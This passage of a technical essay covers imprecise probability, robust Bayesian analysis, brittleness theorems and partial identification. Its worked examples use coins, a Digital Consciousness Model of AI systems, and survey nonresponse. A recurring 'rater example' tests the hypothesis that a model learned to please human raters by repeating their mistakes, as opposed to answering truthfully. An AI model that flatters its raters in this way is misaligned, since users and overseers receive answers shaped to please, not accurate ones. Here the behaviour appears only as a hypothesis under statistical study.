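Suppose you judge heads and tails equally plausible because you know the coin is fair, and make no comparison between p and not-p because you have no evidence about either. To go on judging heads and tails equally plausible after learning "heads if and only if p", you must already judge "heads and p" and "tails and not p" equally plausible. By a weak additivity rule, two propositions are equally plausible if the parts they do not share are. "Heads" and "not p" share the case "heads and not p", and the parts they do not share are "heads and p" and "tails and not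 p", so heads is as plausible as not-p. By the same reasoning, tails is as plausible as p. Since heads and tails are equally plausible, p and not-p must be too, which is the comparison you declined to make. Dropping the additivity rule does not help, because then merely learning whether p is true can stop you judging heads and tails equally plausible.

This leaves three options: ignore the known chance, form an opinion about p, or accept losing one's opinion about the coin and give up Reflection in its general form. Eva and Stern do not choose between them. Believers in a single prior take the second. The argument therefore shows that avoiding dilation means either ignoring a known chance or giving up the distinction between even odds and no opinion, but it does not show that dilation is harmless.

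Eva and Stern point out a limit to this result. If the coin is known to favour heads, a credal set can still lose the judgement that heads is more probable than tails, whereas some purely comparative orderings keep it. With a 0.6 chance of heads, the probability of heads after the announcement "heads if and only if p" is 0.6q / [0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)], where q is the probability of p. This is below 0.5 whenever q is below 0.4. In this version, the loss comes from using sets. But the loss also seems right, because if p has a probability of 0.1, the announcement is good evidence for tails, so I would not count it against sets as reports of ignorance.

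### Why a very wide set cannot learn

Inertia is a more serious problem for a predictor, because it can block ordinary learning. Consider a coin of unknown bias and a credal set that contains every Beta(α, β) prior for it. After k heads in n tosses, a member gives heads on the next toss a probability of

(α + k) / (α + β + n).

If s = α + β, setting α = c(s + n) − k makes the probability exactly c, for any c strictly between 0 and 1. This α lies between 0 and s, as it must, when s is large enough. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, the member Beta(4900, 100) still gives heads a probability of 5,400/6,000, or 0.9. The interval for the next toss therefore stays at 0 to 1, excluding the endpoints, after any finite sequence of tosses.

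Each member's probability of heads would eventually approach the observed frequency. After a million tosses, half of them heads, Beta(4900, 100) gives about 0.502. But the set contains priors that respond arbitrarily slowly to data, so after any number of tosses some members have barely changed.

Joyce accepts this result. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the bias also knows nothing about how observed frequencies should change their opinion. He mentions, without endorsing it, the possible remedy of excluding priors whose initial probability of heads is close to 0 or 1, and priors that rule out a whole range of biases. Vallinder proves that this does not work. If the initial interval is 0.1 to 0.9, the interval after any record of tosses still contains that whole range. For instance, a prior with α = 85,350 and β = 14,650 has an initial probability of heads of about 0.854, and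 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses that probability is still 0.85.

Excluding extreme priors does help in the rater example, because the two hypotheses there fix the likelihood ratio. With priors for H1 between 0.1 and 0.9, three audited items on which the model repeats the raters' mistake give an interval from 0.00002 to 0.001. If the set instead contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, a prior of 0.999999 falls only to about 0.993, higher priors fall even less, and the interval stays at 0 to 1. It would also stay at 0 to 1 after 10,000 checkable items, where a wide interval is right because the data are uninformative. Users of a predictor with this set therefore could not tell from the interval which kind of evidence it had received.

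### From one coin to almost everything

Vallinder argues that the problem extends far beyond coins. On his assumptions, a rational person's interval for any proposition is 0 to 1 unless their evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation. They can still make a few comparisons, such as judging four heads in a row more probable than five, but they can't make nearly all of the judgements people ordinarily make. His example is a friend who loves spicy food and occasionally orders an extremely hot curry. A probability of 0.001 that the friend will have it tonight seems too low and 0.9 seems too high, but a rational person could rule out neither.

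The argument depends on the assumptions that the set contains all and only the distributions compatible with the evidence, that compatibility is objective, and that very little restricts the set before any evidence arrives. The restrictions Vallinder allows are deference to known chances and to experts, reasoning from physical symmetries, and perhaps a ban on probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything uncertain. Apart from that ban, these constrain your beliefs only if you know a chance, a symmetry or an expert's opinion. They do not settle how probable it is that someone is an expert, or that the time of day makes no difference to a coin. Those propositions also start with the interval from 0 to 1, so you can't use them to narrow anything else.

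This undermines the evidential reading's rule for choosing a credal set, because including every distribution that the evidence does not exclude makes learnable questions look unanswerable. A set can still represent ignorance, but it has to be restricted on grounds other than the evidence. Vallinder thinks that those who want imprecise beliefs should either admit that the initial set is largely a matter of choice or add structure, for example by weighting the distributions and updating the weights as evidence arrives. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, one could then be more confident that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is between 0.6 and 1, even if every distribution remained in the set.

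### Near-ignorance and the choice of s

The set of all Beta priors is inert because s has no upper limit. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes it. For a coin, the model contains every Beta(α, β) prior with α + β = s, so α can be anything between 0 and s. Before any tosses, the interval for heads is 0 to 1. After k heads in n tosses, the bounds are

k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s).

These are the lowest and highest frequencies of heads possible after adding s imaginary tosses with unknown results. The gap between them is s / (n + s), which shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

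| s | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 700 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.699 to 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| 10 | 0.350 to 0.850 | 0.693 to 0.703 |
| 100 | 0.064 to 0.973 | 0.636 to 0.727 |

The model extends to any number of outcomes by using Dirichlet distributions in place of Beta distributions. Unlike the principle of indifference, it gives an outcome the same probability bounds regardless of how many other outcomes one lists.

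However, no evidence determines s, and the initial interval is 0 to 1 for every s, so it doesn't reveal s either. Choosing s expresses an opinion about how quickly to learn, or equivalently about how much the tosses resemble each other. With t = α/s, a member gives two tosses different results with probability 2t(1 − t) × s/(s + 1), which is at most s / [2(s + 1)]. This maximum is about 0.495 for s = 100 but only 1/3 for s = 2. So with s = 2, before the first toss, every member gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two results will be the same, even though the set is vacuous about the next result. Statisticians call such sets "near-ignorance" priors because they are vacuous about the next toss but not about everything.

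Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* about wide sets that leave out the extreme distributions. Before any evidence, every distribution in such a set gives probability zero to an infinite sequence of tosses being all heads. Only a vacuous set avoids every such commitment, and updating a vacuous set member by member never narrows its predictions about future tosses.

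The uniform prior is the member of the s = 2 model with α = β = 1, and it gives heads a probability of 0.667 after 7 heads in 10 tosses. Walley's model avoids the arbitrary choice of an initial probability but still requires an arbitrary choice of s, which sets how much weight the prior gets relative to the data. A predictor can at least publish s and show how the answer would change with a different value. For a yes-or-no question such as H1, the corresponding choice is how close to 0 and 1 the prior probabilities may be.

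### Discarding members that predicted badly

Another response to inertia is to keep the very wide set and change the update rule. The simplest version discards every member that gave the evidence a probability below some fixed threshold, and updates the rest. Vallinder objects that the result can then depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, that the set may end up empty, and that discarding these members goes beyond the evidence.

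Alpha Cut, which the philosopher Seamus Bradley has defended, compares members with each other instead. It discards any member that gave the evidence less than a chosen fraction of the highest probability any member gave it. The best predictor always survives, so the set cannot become empty.

Alpha Cut works well in the rater example, starting from the vacuous set with a fraction of 0.5. A member with prior x for H1 gives the three audited mistakes a probability of x × 0.000125 + (1 − x) × 0.857. The highest value is 0.857, at x = 0, so the rule discards members that give less than half of that, which are those with x above about 0.5. The interval for H1 then shrinks to between 0 and 0.00015. After 10,000 checkable items, all members have given the record the same probability, so the rule discards none and the interval is still 0 to 1. Unlike member-by-member updating of the same set, Alpha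 Cut distinguishes informative from uninformative data.

It can also discard members on very little evidence. Peden and colleagues, in *Economics and Philosophy*, test it with a fraction of 0.75 on a set whose extremes are Beta(1, 99) and Beta(99, 1). After a single toss lands heads, the rule discards every member that put the probability of heads below about 0.743, including the fair-coin hypothesis and Beta(70, 30), which gave heads a probability of 0.7. A fraction of 0.5 would keep the fair coin, but for a six-sided die it would still discard the uniform distribution after one throw. This is a serious objection to using the rule in a predictor, because the predictor would overstate what one observation shows.

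Two of their other objections depend more on how they apply the rule. In one example, after three heads and one tail, their Alpha Cut agent has an interval of 0.736 to 0.981 for heads and 0.721 to 0.962 for tails. It would therefore pay 0.6 for a bet on each, spending 1.2 to receive a certain 1. The intervals conflict because the agent cuts the set separately for each event, keeping the members that give that event the highest probabilities. A single cut, based on how well members predicted the four tosses, would leave one set for both events, and its lower probabilities for heads and tails could not add up to more than 1.

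In the second objection, an agent starts with a vacuous set and sees a coin land heads 200 times in a row. Its interval for the probability of heads becomes 0.75 to 1 after the first toss and then never changes. This happens if the agent judges members of the set on one toss at a time, because a member that always gives heads a probability of 0.8 passes every time. But that member gives 200 heads in a row a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and judging members on the whole record would raise the lower bound to about 0.9986. The result therefore depends on how the agent divides up the record, which is a defect, but a different one from being unable to learn.

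Peden and colleagues also ran a betting simulation with coins of five different biases. In each of 1,000 games, an agent saw four more tosses and could then bet on the next one. The agent with a single uniform prior did at least as well as any other. The agents using Alpha Cut and member-by-member updating started from the same wide set and used the same decision rule. Their results did not differ significantly from each other, and both did worse than the uniform prior when the coin was strongly biased. Since α + β = 100 at both extremes of their set, these agents learnt at about the slow rate shown in the bottom row of the table above. Peden and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower set would do better but would represent less of the initial ignorance. The result counts against very wide sets in short-run betting, but it doesn't show that the agents' reports were inaccurate.

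Alpha Cut can also lead an agent to accept a series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss. Member-by-member updating carries a similar risk under some decision rules, because the agent may reverse its plans after updating. Infra-Bayesianism's update rule is designed to prevent these reversals.

Peden and colleagues argue that anyone willing to accept Alpha Cut's drawbacks should prefer Calibration, which avoids many of its problems in the betting task and is in a similar position on losses over time. Calibration derives intervals from information about physical probabilities, such as observed frequencies. In Henry Kyburg's version, the interval itself is the belief. Pedersen and Wheeler note that Kyburg avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which conflicts with Bayes' rule. Jon Williamson instead uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose a single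 distribution within the interval.

Williamson's last step replaces the interval with a single probability, which no longer shows ignorance. If nothing restricts the probability of H1, maximum entropy gives 0.5, the same as a single even prior. Kyburg's version keeps the interval but requires frequencies from a relevant class of cases, such as audits of many models trained in the same way.

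## Robust Bayesian analysis over a class of priors

A statistician who doubts the prior in an ordinary Bayesian analysis can repeat the analysis with other priors and see whether the answer changes. Robust Bayesian analysis does this for a whole class of priors at once. The calculation is the same as updating each member of a credal set, but the class can be used just to test how much the answer depends on the prior, even if it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs.

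The statistician chooses a base prior that seems reasonable and a class of priors around it, then computes the smallest and largest posterior answers that priors in the class give. If this range is narrow enough for the purpose, they report it. If it is too wide, they look for more evidence or for reasons to exclude some priors. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, describes the simplest case, in which a hypothesis is either true or false. Updating the lowest and highest prior probabilities then gives the limits of the posterior probability. Bowater regards this sort of sensitivity analysis as the motivation for theories of imprecise probability such as Levi's and Walley's.

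### Two hypotheses

Suppose the prior probability of H1 lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the data favour H1 over H2 with a likelihood ratio of 20. The lowest prior odds are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, so the lowest posterior odds are 16.4, which is a probability of 0.942. A prior of 0.55 gives the highest posterior probability, 0.961. If the prior range is 0.05 to 0.95 instead, the same data give a posterior between 0.513 and 0.997, which shows little more than that H1 is more likely than not.

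To bring the lower bound up to a target t from a lowest prior of a, one needs

likelihood ratio = [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − a) / a].

| Prior range for H1 | Posterior range with a likelihood ratio of 20 | Ratio needed for a lower bound of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.942 to 0.961 | 23 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.870 to 0.984 | 57 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.513 to 0.997 | 361 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.168 to 0.9995 | 1,881 |

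In the rater example, two true answers on audited items that the raters get wrong give a ratio of 19², or 361. A statistician with a wide range can therefore use the calculation to work out what kind of evidence to look for and how much.

Evidence multiplies the lowest and highest odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the ratio between them never changes. The interval of probabilities narrows only when the evidence moves both ends towards 0 or both towards 1.

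### What the classes let vary

With two hypotheses, a class of priors is just an interval. With more, one also has to decide in what ways a prior may differ from the base. The ε-contamination class contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε q

where π₀ is the base prior and q can be any distribution. Every hypothesis keeps at least a share 1 − ε of its base probability, and the remaining ε can go anywhere. With an even base prior on two hypotheses, ε = 0.1 gives the range from 0.45 to 0.55, and ε = 0.9 gives 0.05 to 0.95.

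As *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) notes, the corners of this class are the priors in which q puts all its probability on a single hypothesis. The extreme posteriors occur at corners, which leads to a closed formula. For an event A, let p₀ be its posterior under the base prior, and let m₀ be the probability that the base prior gives the data. Let L(A) be the highest likelihood of any hypothesis in A, and L(not A) the highest likelihood of any hypothesis outside it. Then

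lower bound = (1 − ε) m₀ p₀ / [(1 − ε) m₀ + ε L(not A)]

upper bound = [(1 − ε) m₀ p₀ + ε L(A)] / [(1 − ε) m₀ + ε L(A)].

The lower bound on the posterior probability of A comes from putting the free ε of prior mass on the best-fitting hypothesis outside A, and the upper bound comes from putting it on the best-fitting one inside A.

The density-ratio class instead contains every prior under which the ratio of any two hypotheses' probabilities (or densities) stays within a chosen factor k of their ratio under the base prior. The likelihoods are the same for every prior, so the same limit applies after updating. The posterior odds of A therefore lie between the base posterior odds divided by k and those odds multiplied by k.

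A coin shows how much the choice between these classes can matter. Suppose the base prior for the coin's bias is uniform, and the question is whether the bias exceeds 0.7:

| Data | Base prior alone | ε-contamination, ε = 0.1 | Density ratio, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.43 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.49 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.39 to 0.59 |

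More data make the contamination range much wider because q can put all its probability on a bias just above or just below 0.7. Such a bias fits the record about 3 times as well as the uniform prior after ten tosses and about 28 times as well after a thousand. The density-ratio class does not allow such spikes. Whether the bias exceeds 0.7 is an unusually hard question because the observed frequency is exactly 0.7. For the question of whether the bias exceeds 0.5, the contamination range is 0.78 to 0.91 after ten tosses, and both ends are practically 1 after a thousand.

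Some other classes can eliminate a hypothesis, which ordinary ε-contamination never does. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang, 2019) also considers geometric contamination, in which the prior is proportional to π₀^(1−ε) × q^ε. Because this formula multiplies the two distributions, any q that gives a hypothesis probability 0 eliminates it, however small ε is, so one has to restrict q. The total variation class contains every prior that gives each event a probability within ε of its base probability, so it can eliminate any hypothesis whose base probability is below ε.

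### How a tiny change can move a posterior almost anywhere

So far only the prior has varied, but in practice each hypothesis's predictions are uncertain too. Under H1 in the rater example, the model answers each item correctly with probability 0.95, so even the most probable record of 10,000 answers has probability 0.95^10,000, which is less than 10⁻²²². If we change H1 to give probability 0 to the record the model actually produced, and spread that record's probability over the others, no event's probability changes by more than 10⁻²²², but the posterior of the altered H1 is 0.

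Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove that continuous models are generally this sensitive. A statistician estimates some feature of an unknown distribution, such as its mean, from n independent measurements, each made to within δ. The statistician starts with a prior over a family of candidate distributions, and each candidate may then change by a small amount α. However small α is, if δ is small enough, the posterior estimates from the altered models cover the whole range of values possible under the base prior. This holds for any number of measurements, whatever their values. The only substantial condition is that, under every candidate, the probability of a neighbourhood of any point goes to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, and most standard continuous models meet it.

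Their example uses distributions between 0 and 1, indexed by a parameter θ, with most of the probability near 1 when θ is near 1 and near 0 when θ is near 0. With a uniform prior on θ, the estimated mean is about 1/2, and it stays there after a single measurement of 0.5. Now suppose that every distribution with θ below 0.999 has its density cut to a billionth of its original value in a tiny interval around 0.5. Only the distributions with θ above 0.999 still give the measurement an appreciable probability, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Making the same cut to every distribution with θ above 0.001 instead moves the estimate to nearly 0.

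These changes are small in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. The theorem also holds for the Prokhorov metric, which treats two distributions as close if slightly shifting the outcomes of one nearly produces the other. Neither measure limits the ratio between the old and new probabilities of the observed data, and the posterior depends on such ratios. The problem does not arise for coin tosses if one changes only each coin's chance of heads. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag with one coin that always lands heads and 101 fair ones. After ten tosses that all land heads, the probability of having drawn the unfair coin is about 0.91, and small errors in the number of coins or their fairness barely change it.

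A companion paper, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan's *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), considers another sense in which models can be close. All the priors in a class agree on the first k moments of the unknown distribution (its mean, the mean of its square and so on) but may differ in every other respect. For any k, the bounds on the posterior mean approach 0 and 1 as the measurements become more precise. But the precision needed can be extreme. For a single measurement with precision δ and a uniform prior on the moments, Owhadi and colleagues show that the highest posterior mean is at least 1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)). This lower bound reaches 0.9 when δ is about 10⁻⁶ for k = 1, and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for k = 3. They accept that at a fixed precision, brittleness may disappear once k is large enough.

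One objection is that nobody would propose a model with a gap exactly where the data happened to fall. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so accepting this objection would mean rejecting robust Bayesian analysis altogether. They are right about worst-case bounds, since the contamination formula also puts q on whichever hypothesis fits best. But they concede that these bounds are not the only measure of robustness. One could instead measure the probability, before any data arrive, that two priors will lead to very different posteriors. A tiny gap fixed in advance will rarely contain the data.

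However, small differences can also matter on this measure. If a prior excludes the true distribution, its posterior always stays away from the truth. Adding some probability, however small in total, can make the posterior converge to the truth if it is suitably spread around it. This seems to be more a reason to include more hypotheses than an argument against Bayes' rule.

Another reply is to admit only candidates that give the data a reasonable probability. Owhadi and colleagues test this on the probability that a quantity exceeds 3/4 when its expected value is 3/8. Before any data, that probability is at most 1/2. If each candidate must give the data between 1/α and α times a reference probability, then for very precise measurements the highest posterior value is 1 / (1 + 1/α²). That is 0.5 for α = 1, 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. This is the earlier two-hypothesis calculation with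 even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of α², the largest the restriction allows. When α = 1, that ratio is 1, so the data are uninformative and the answer is perfectly robust.

If the restriction applies to each of n measurements separately with a factor γ, the largest ratio is γ²ⁿ, which exceeds 13,000 for γ = 1.1 and 50 measurements. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic. I think the calculation supports the narrower conclusion that a range over priors is informative only if something also limits the likelihood ratios.

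Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that if likelihoods are bounded, a sufficiently small change in the prior or the log-likelihood moves the posterior by at most a constant times the size of the change, for several common measures of distance. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it looks like the opposite, because Sprungk measures a change in the log-likelihood by its average size over the prior. Reducing a density to a billionth of its value changes its logarithm by about 21, so the gap in the example is a large change by this measure.

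Sprungk's constant for changes to the prior in total variation is 2/Z, where Z is the prior average of the likelihood, scaled to have a maximum of 1. For the coin above, the constant is about 6 after ten tosses and 55 after a thousand. The posterior therefore becomes less stable as it concentrates, which is also why the contamination range widened.

### A current case: the Digital Consciousness Model

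*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian methods to the question of whether AI systems are conscious. Its model includes 13 "stances", which range from scientific theories of consciousness to informal views, such as the view that a conscious system seems like a person in conversation. For large language models (LLMs) and chickens, experts estimated the probability that the system has each of 206 indicators, such as consistent preferences. Each stance makes its own assumptions about how strongly the indicators count for or against consciousness, and so leads to its own posterior. The model then averages these posteriors, weighting each by how plausible experts find the stance.

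Every system starts with the same prior of 1/6, which Shiller and colleagues chose partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. The last column below shows what Bayes' rule gives for priors from 0.1 to 0.9 if the likelihood ratio stays fixed:

| System | Reported posterior (prior 1/6) | Reported likelihood ratio | Range for priors from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28.33 | 0.76 to 0.996 |
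| Chickens | 0.49 | 4.6 | 0.34 to 0.98 |
| LLMs of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.79 |

ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, gets a posterior of 0.006. Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that LLMs have an 8 per cent chance of being conscious. The table supports their warning, since the figure for LLMs could be almost anything.

Their own tests used priors with averages of 0.1, 1/6, 0.5 and 0.9, including two at 0.5, one more confident than the other. The posteriors changed greatly from prior to prior, but with one exception, the direction of each update stayed the same, and so did the ranking of the systems.

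Part of this agreement follows from Bayes' rule. Under a single stance with a fixed likelihood ratio below 1, the posterior is lower than the prior whatever the prior is, and systems that share a prior always rank in the order of their ratios. Averaging over stances does not guarantee either result. Suppose two equally weighted stances have likelihood ratios of 10 and 0.1. A prior of 1/6 then rises to an average posterior of 0.34, but a prior of 5/6 falls to 0.66. The finding that the overall direction held in the tests is therefore informative.

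The exception was the probability that LLMs are conscious under one stance, which rose from the less confident prior of 0.5 and fell from the more confident one. Shiller and colleagues suspect that uncertainty within the stance explains this. However, when the model analyses one system at a time, only the average of the prior distribution should affect the probability that the system is conscious, as with the distribution of q in the rater example. Random variation between simulations could also explain the result.

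The ranking also depends on giving every system the same prior. With a prior of 0.9 for LLMs and 0.1 for chickens, the likelihood ratios in the table would give posteriors of 0.79 for LLMs and 0.34 for chickens. Few people would choose those priors, but a class that let each system's prior vary separately would include them.

Changing the likelihoods also had large effects, which varying only the prior would not have revealed. In one test, Shiller and colleagues reduced the nine grades of evidential strength in their model to five. The updates generally kept their direction, but the posterior for humans fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4 under global workspace theory, which links consciousness to the broadcasting of information within a system.

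### Is the class as arbitrary as a single prior?

Someone who cannot justify a prior of 0.5 will find it hard to justify limits of 0.05 and 0.95. Lowering the bottom limit from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the likelihood ratio needed for a lower posterior bound of 0.95 from 361 to 456, and there may be no evidence to favour one bottom limit over the other. An analyst who wants to call a result robust can also choose a narrow class of priors.

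The form of the class raises the same problem. Owhadi and colleagues point out that a class with finitely many adjustable parameters presupposes infinite information, because it fixes every other feature of the prior. Their brittleness theorems apply to classes that specify only finitely many features and leave the rest open. A statistician may therefore have to choose between a class that assumes too much and one that gives no useful answer. Bowater makes the related complaint that, in theories of imprecise probability, assumptions weak enough for everyone to accept lead to inferences that may be too vague.

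Defenders can reply that publishing the class of priors shows how much the answer depends on the prior. A reader who sees that the answer ranges from 0.513 to 0.997 knows that the prior matters, but could not tell this from the single figure of 0.952 that an even prior gives. Errors in the limits of the class are also easier to interpret than errors in a single prior, because enlarging the class can only widen the range, while changing a single prior can move the answer up or down.

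For two simple hypotheses, one could publish the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. But H2 in the rater example combines two rules, pleasing a single rater and pleasing the majority of a panel. Suppose that on an audited item the single rater is wrong, the majority is right, and the model gives the true answer. The likelihood ratio of H1 to H2 is then anywhere between 1 and 19, depending on how one divides the probability of H2 between the two rules. Using a class of priors shows this dependence, which a single published ratio would leave out.

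The other main reply is that a conclusion shared by the whole class does not require choosing a prior within it. Suppose a decision depends only on whether H1 has a probability above 0.9. A likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of H1 raises every prior between 0.45 and 0.55 above that threshold. This is a good reason to prefer a class to a single prior, but the choice of the class's limits is still arbitrary. Agreement within the class also does not make the conclusion true, since all the priors can agree on a hypothesis that fits the data badly, as in the earlier example of misspecification.

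An analyst can avoid choosing limits for the prior by reporting the prior at which the conclusion changes. With a likelihood ratio of 20, H1 has a posterior above 0.9 for every prior above 0.31, and readers can judge whether a lower prior is reasonable. Under ε-contamination around an even prior, the conclusion holds for any ε below 0.38. The analyst must still choose the hypotheses and the form of the class, so this method removes only part of the arbitrariness. But it shows how much the evidence contributed. Checkable items leave the odds unchanged, so after any number of them a posterior above 0.9 still requires a prior above 0.9.

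## Questions the data cannot settle

In the rater example, checkable items do not change the odds. More often, data rule out some answers but leave a range open, which econometricians call partial identification. The standard example is a survey that some people do not answer.

### The people who do not respond

Suppose a survey office contacts a random sample of a large population with a yes-or-no question. Of the people it contacts, 80 per cent respond, and 60 per cent of those say yes. The share of the whole population that would say yes is then

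0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × q = 0.48 + 0.2q

where q is the share of yes among people who don't respond. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the population share lies between 0.48 and 0.68. A larger sample makes the 80 and 60 per cent more accurate, but it contains no information about q. The width of the range is always the share of people who do not respond. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls this range the identification region. Other economists call it the identified set.

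To get a single number, the office has to assume something about the 20 per cent who did not respond. If they resemble the respondents, q is 0.6 and so is the population share. According to Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, government agencies usually make an assumption of this kind, often within groups of similar people. The survey data cannot refute such an assumption. A weaker one, that q lies between 0.4 and 0.8, puts the population share between 0.56 and 0.64. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

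Some assumptions narrow the range and can also be tested. Suppose the office sent a reminder to a random half of the sample. With the reminder, 90 per cent responded and half of them said yes, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.55. Without it, 70 per cent responded and 73 per cent of them said yes, which gives 0.51 to 0.81. If the reminder affects only whether people respond, not what they think, the population share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.51 and 0.55. In the whole sample, 80 per cent still responded and 60 per cent of them said yes, but a population share of 0.6 is no longer possible. If the two ranges had not overlapped, the assumption about the reminder would have been false.

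Without any such assumption, a real poll may leave almost everything open. For a New York Times/Siena College poll of the 2024 presidential race, callers tried more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4 per cent. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4 per cent preferred Donald Trump. The range for all voters is therefore 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. The newspaper reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose reporting

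total margin of error = ½ √(r² / N + (1 − r)²)

where r is the response rate and N the number of respondents. This is the worst-case root mean squared error of an estimate at the middle of the range, and for this poll it is about 49 points.

A pollster could reply that polls rarely miss by nearly that much, and that past election results are evidence about people who don't respond. This is a good reply if nonrespondents in this election resemble those in earlier ones. Dominitz and Manski point out that making the argument statistically means treating polls as random draws from a hypothetical population of polls, which has long been controversial. They also show how to calculate the margin when a pollster is willing to state bounds on nonrespondents' preferences.

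### The part of a prior that never changes

Let φ stand for everything that determines the distribution of the data. In the survey, this is the response rate and the share of yes among respondents. Let θ be the quantity of interest, here the population share. Any prior over both is the product of a prior for φ and a prior for θ given φ. Since θ makes no difference to the data D once φ is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

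p(θ, φ | D) = [p(D | φ) p(φ) / p(D)] × p(θ | φ)

= p(φ | D) × p(θ | φ).

The expression in square brackets is Bayes' rule for φ alone. The data do not change the other factor, p(θ | φ).

Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace this observation back at least to Joseph Kadane in 1974. Dennis Lindley had remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability causes "no real difficulty" in the Bayesian approach (quoted in San Martin and Gonzalez, 2010). Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1), but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

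In the survey, q is such a quantity if the prior treats it as independent of φ. If the prior links them, the posterior for q can change a lot. Suppose Anna is certain that silent people would say yes exactly as often as respondents do, and Ben is certain that they would say yes exactly as often as respondents say no. Before the survey, both expect about half of each group to say yes. After a large survey puts the share of yes answers among respondents at 0.6, Anna concludes that q is 0.6 and Ben that it is 0.4. Their opinions about q are now precise and further apart, although nobody in the silent group answered. Loh and Phelan (2017) show that people with different priors can disagree forever even when they see the same data, and that more data sometimes increases the disagreement.

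### Credible intervals that are too narrow

A 90 per cent credible interval contains 90 per cent of the posterior probability. A 90 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 90 per cent of repeated samples. When data can settle a question, the two normally coincide in large samples. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) prove that they differ under partial identification. The credible region made up of the values with the highest posterior density leaves out part of the estimated identified set, while confidence intervals extend beyond that set.

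With a uniform prior on q and a very large survey, the posterior for the population share is uniform from 0.48 to 0.68, and the central 90 per cent interval is 0.49 to 0.67. Nothing in the data counts against a share of 0.485. The interval excludes it only because a central 90 per cent interval leaves out 5 per cent of the probability at each end.

The loss is small here, but other priors make it much larger. A Beta(60, 40) prior for q, centred on 0.6, gives an interval of 0.584 to 0.616. A Beta(40, 60) prior gives 0.544 to 0.576. The two intervals do not overlap, yet no sample of any size could favour one over the other. A reader who sees "0.60, plus or minus 0.016" will think that the survey was accurate to within two percentage points. This precision is false because most of it comes from the prior, which is an opinion about people who did not respond.

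Both intervals are calculated correctly. If q were a random draw from Beta(60, 40), the first interval would contain the population share nine times out of ten. According to Moon and Schorfheide, the confidence interval is wider because it has to work for every possible q, including 0 and 1. The data do determine where the range ends. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that, for a broad class of economic models, the posterior density falls to zero exponentially fast outside the identified set but stays above a positive constant inside it.

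### Every prior for the unrevisable part

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call the prior for φ revisable and the prior for θ given φ unrevisable. Their method keeps a single prior for φ and combines it with every prior for θ given φ that puts all its probability on the identified set. Updating each combination gives a class of posteriors.

One can do the calculation without going through the class, by drawing a value of φ from its posterior, working out the two ends of the identified set for that value, and repeating this many times. The averages of the lower and upper ends are the smallest and largest posterior means in the class. The robust credible region is the shortest interval that contains the whole identified set in 90 per cent of the draws, so every posterior in the class gives it a probability of at least 0.9.

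For the survey, suppose the prior for φ is uniform over the possible proportions of people who say yes, say no or don't respond:

| People contacted | 90% credible interval, uniform prior on q | Range of posterior means | 90% robust credible region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 to 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.49 to 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.68 |

The robust region becomes narrower as sampling error disappears, but it stops at the identified set.

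The same draws give a lower probability for a statement, which is the share of draws in which the entire identified set makes it true, and an upper probability, which is the share in which at least part of the set does. The probability that a majority of the population would say yes lies between about 0.10 and 1 with 1,000 people contacted, and between 0 and 1 with 100,000. The interval gets wider because the small survey left some chance that people who respond and say yes are a majority of the population on their own. The large survey rules that out, so the answer depends entirely on the people who don't respond.

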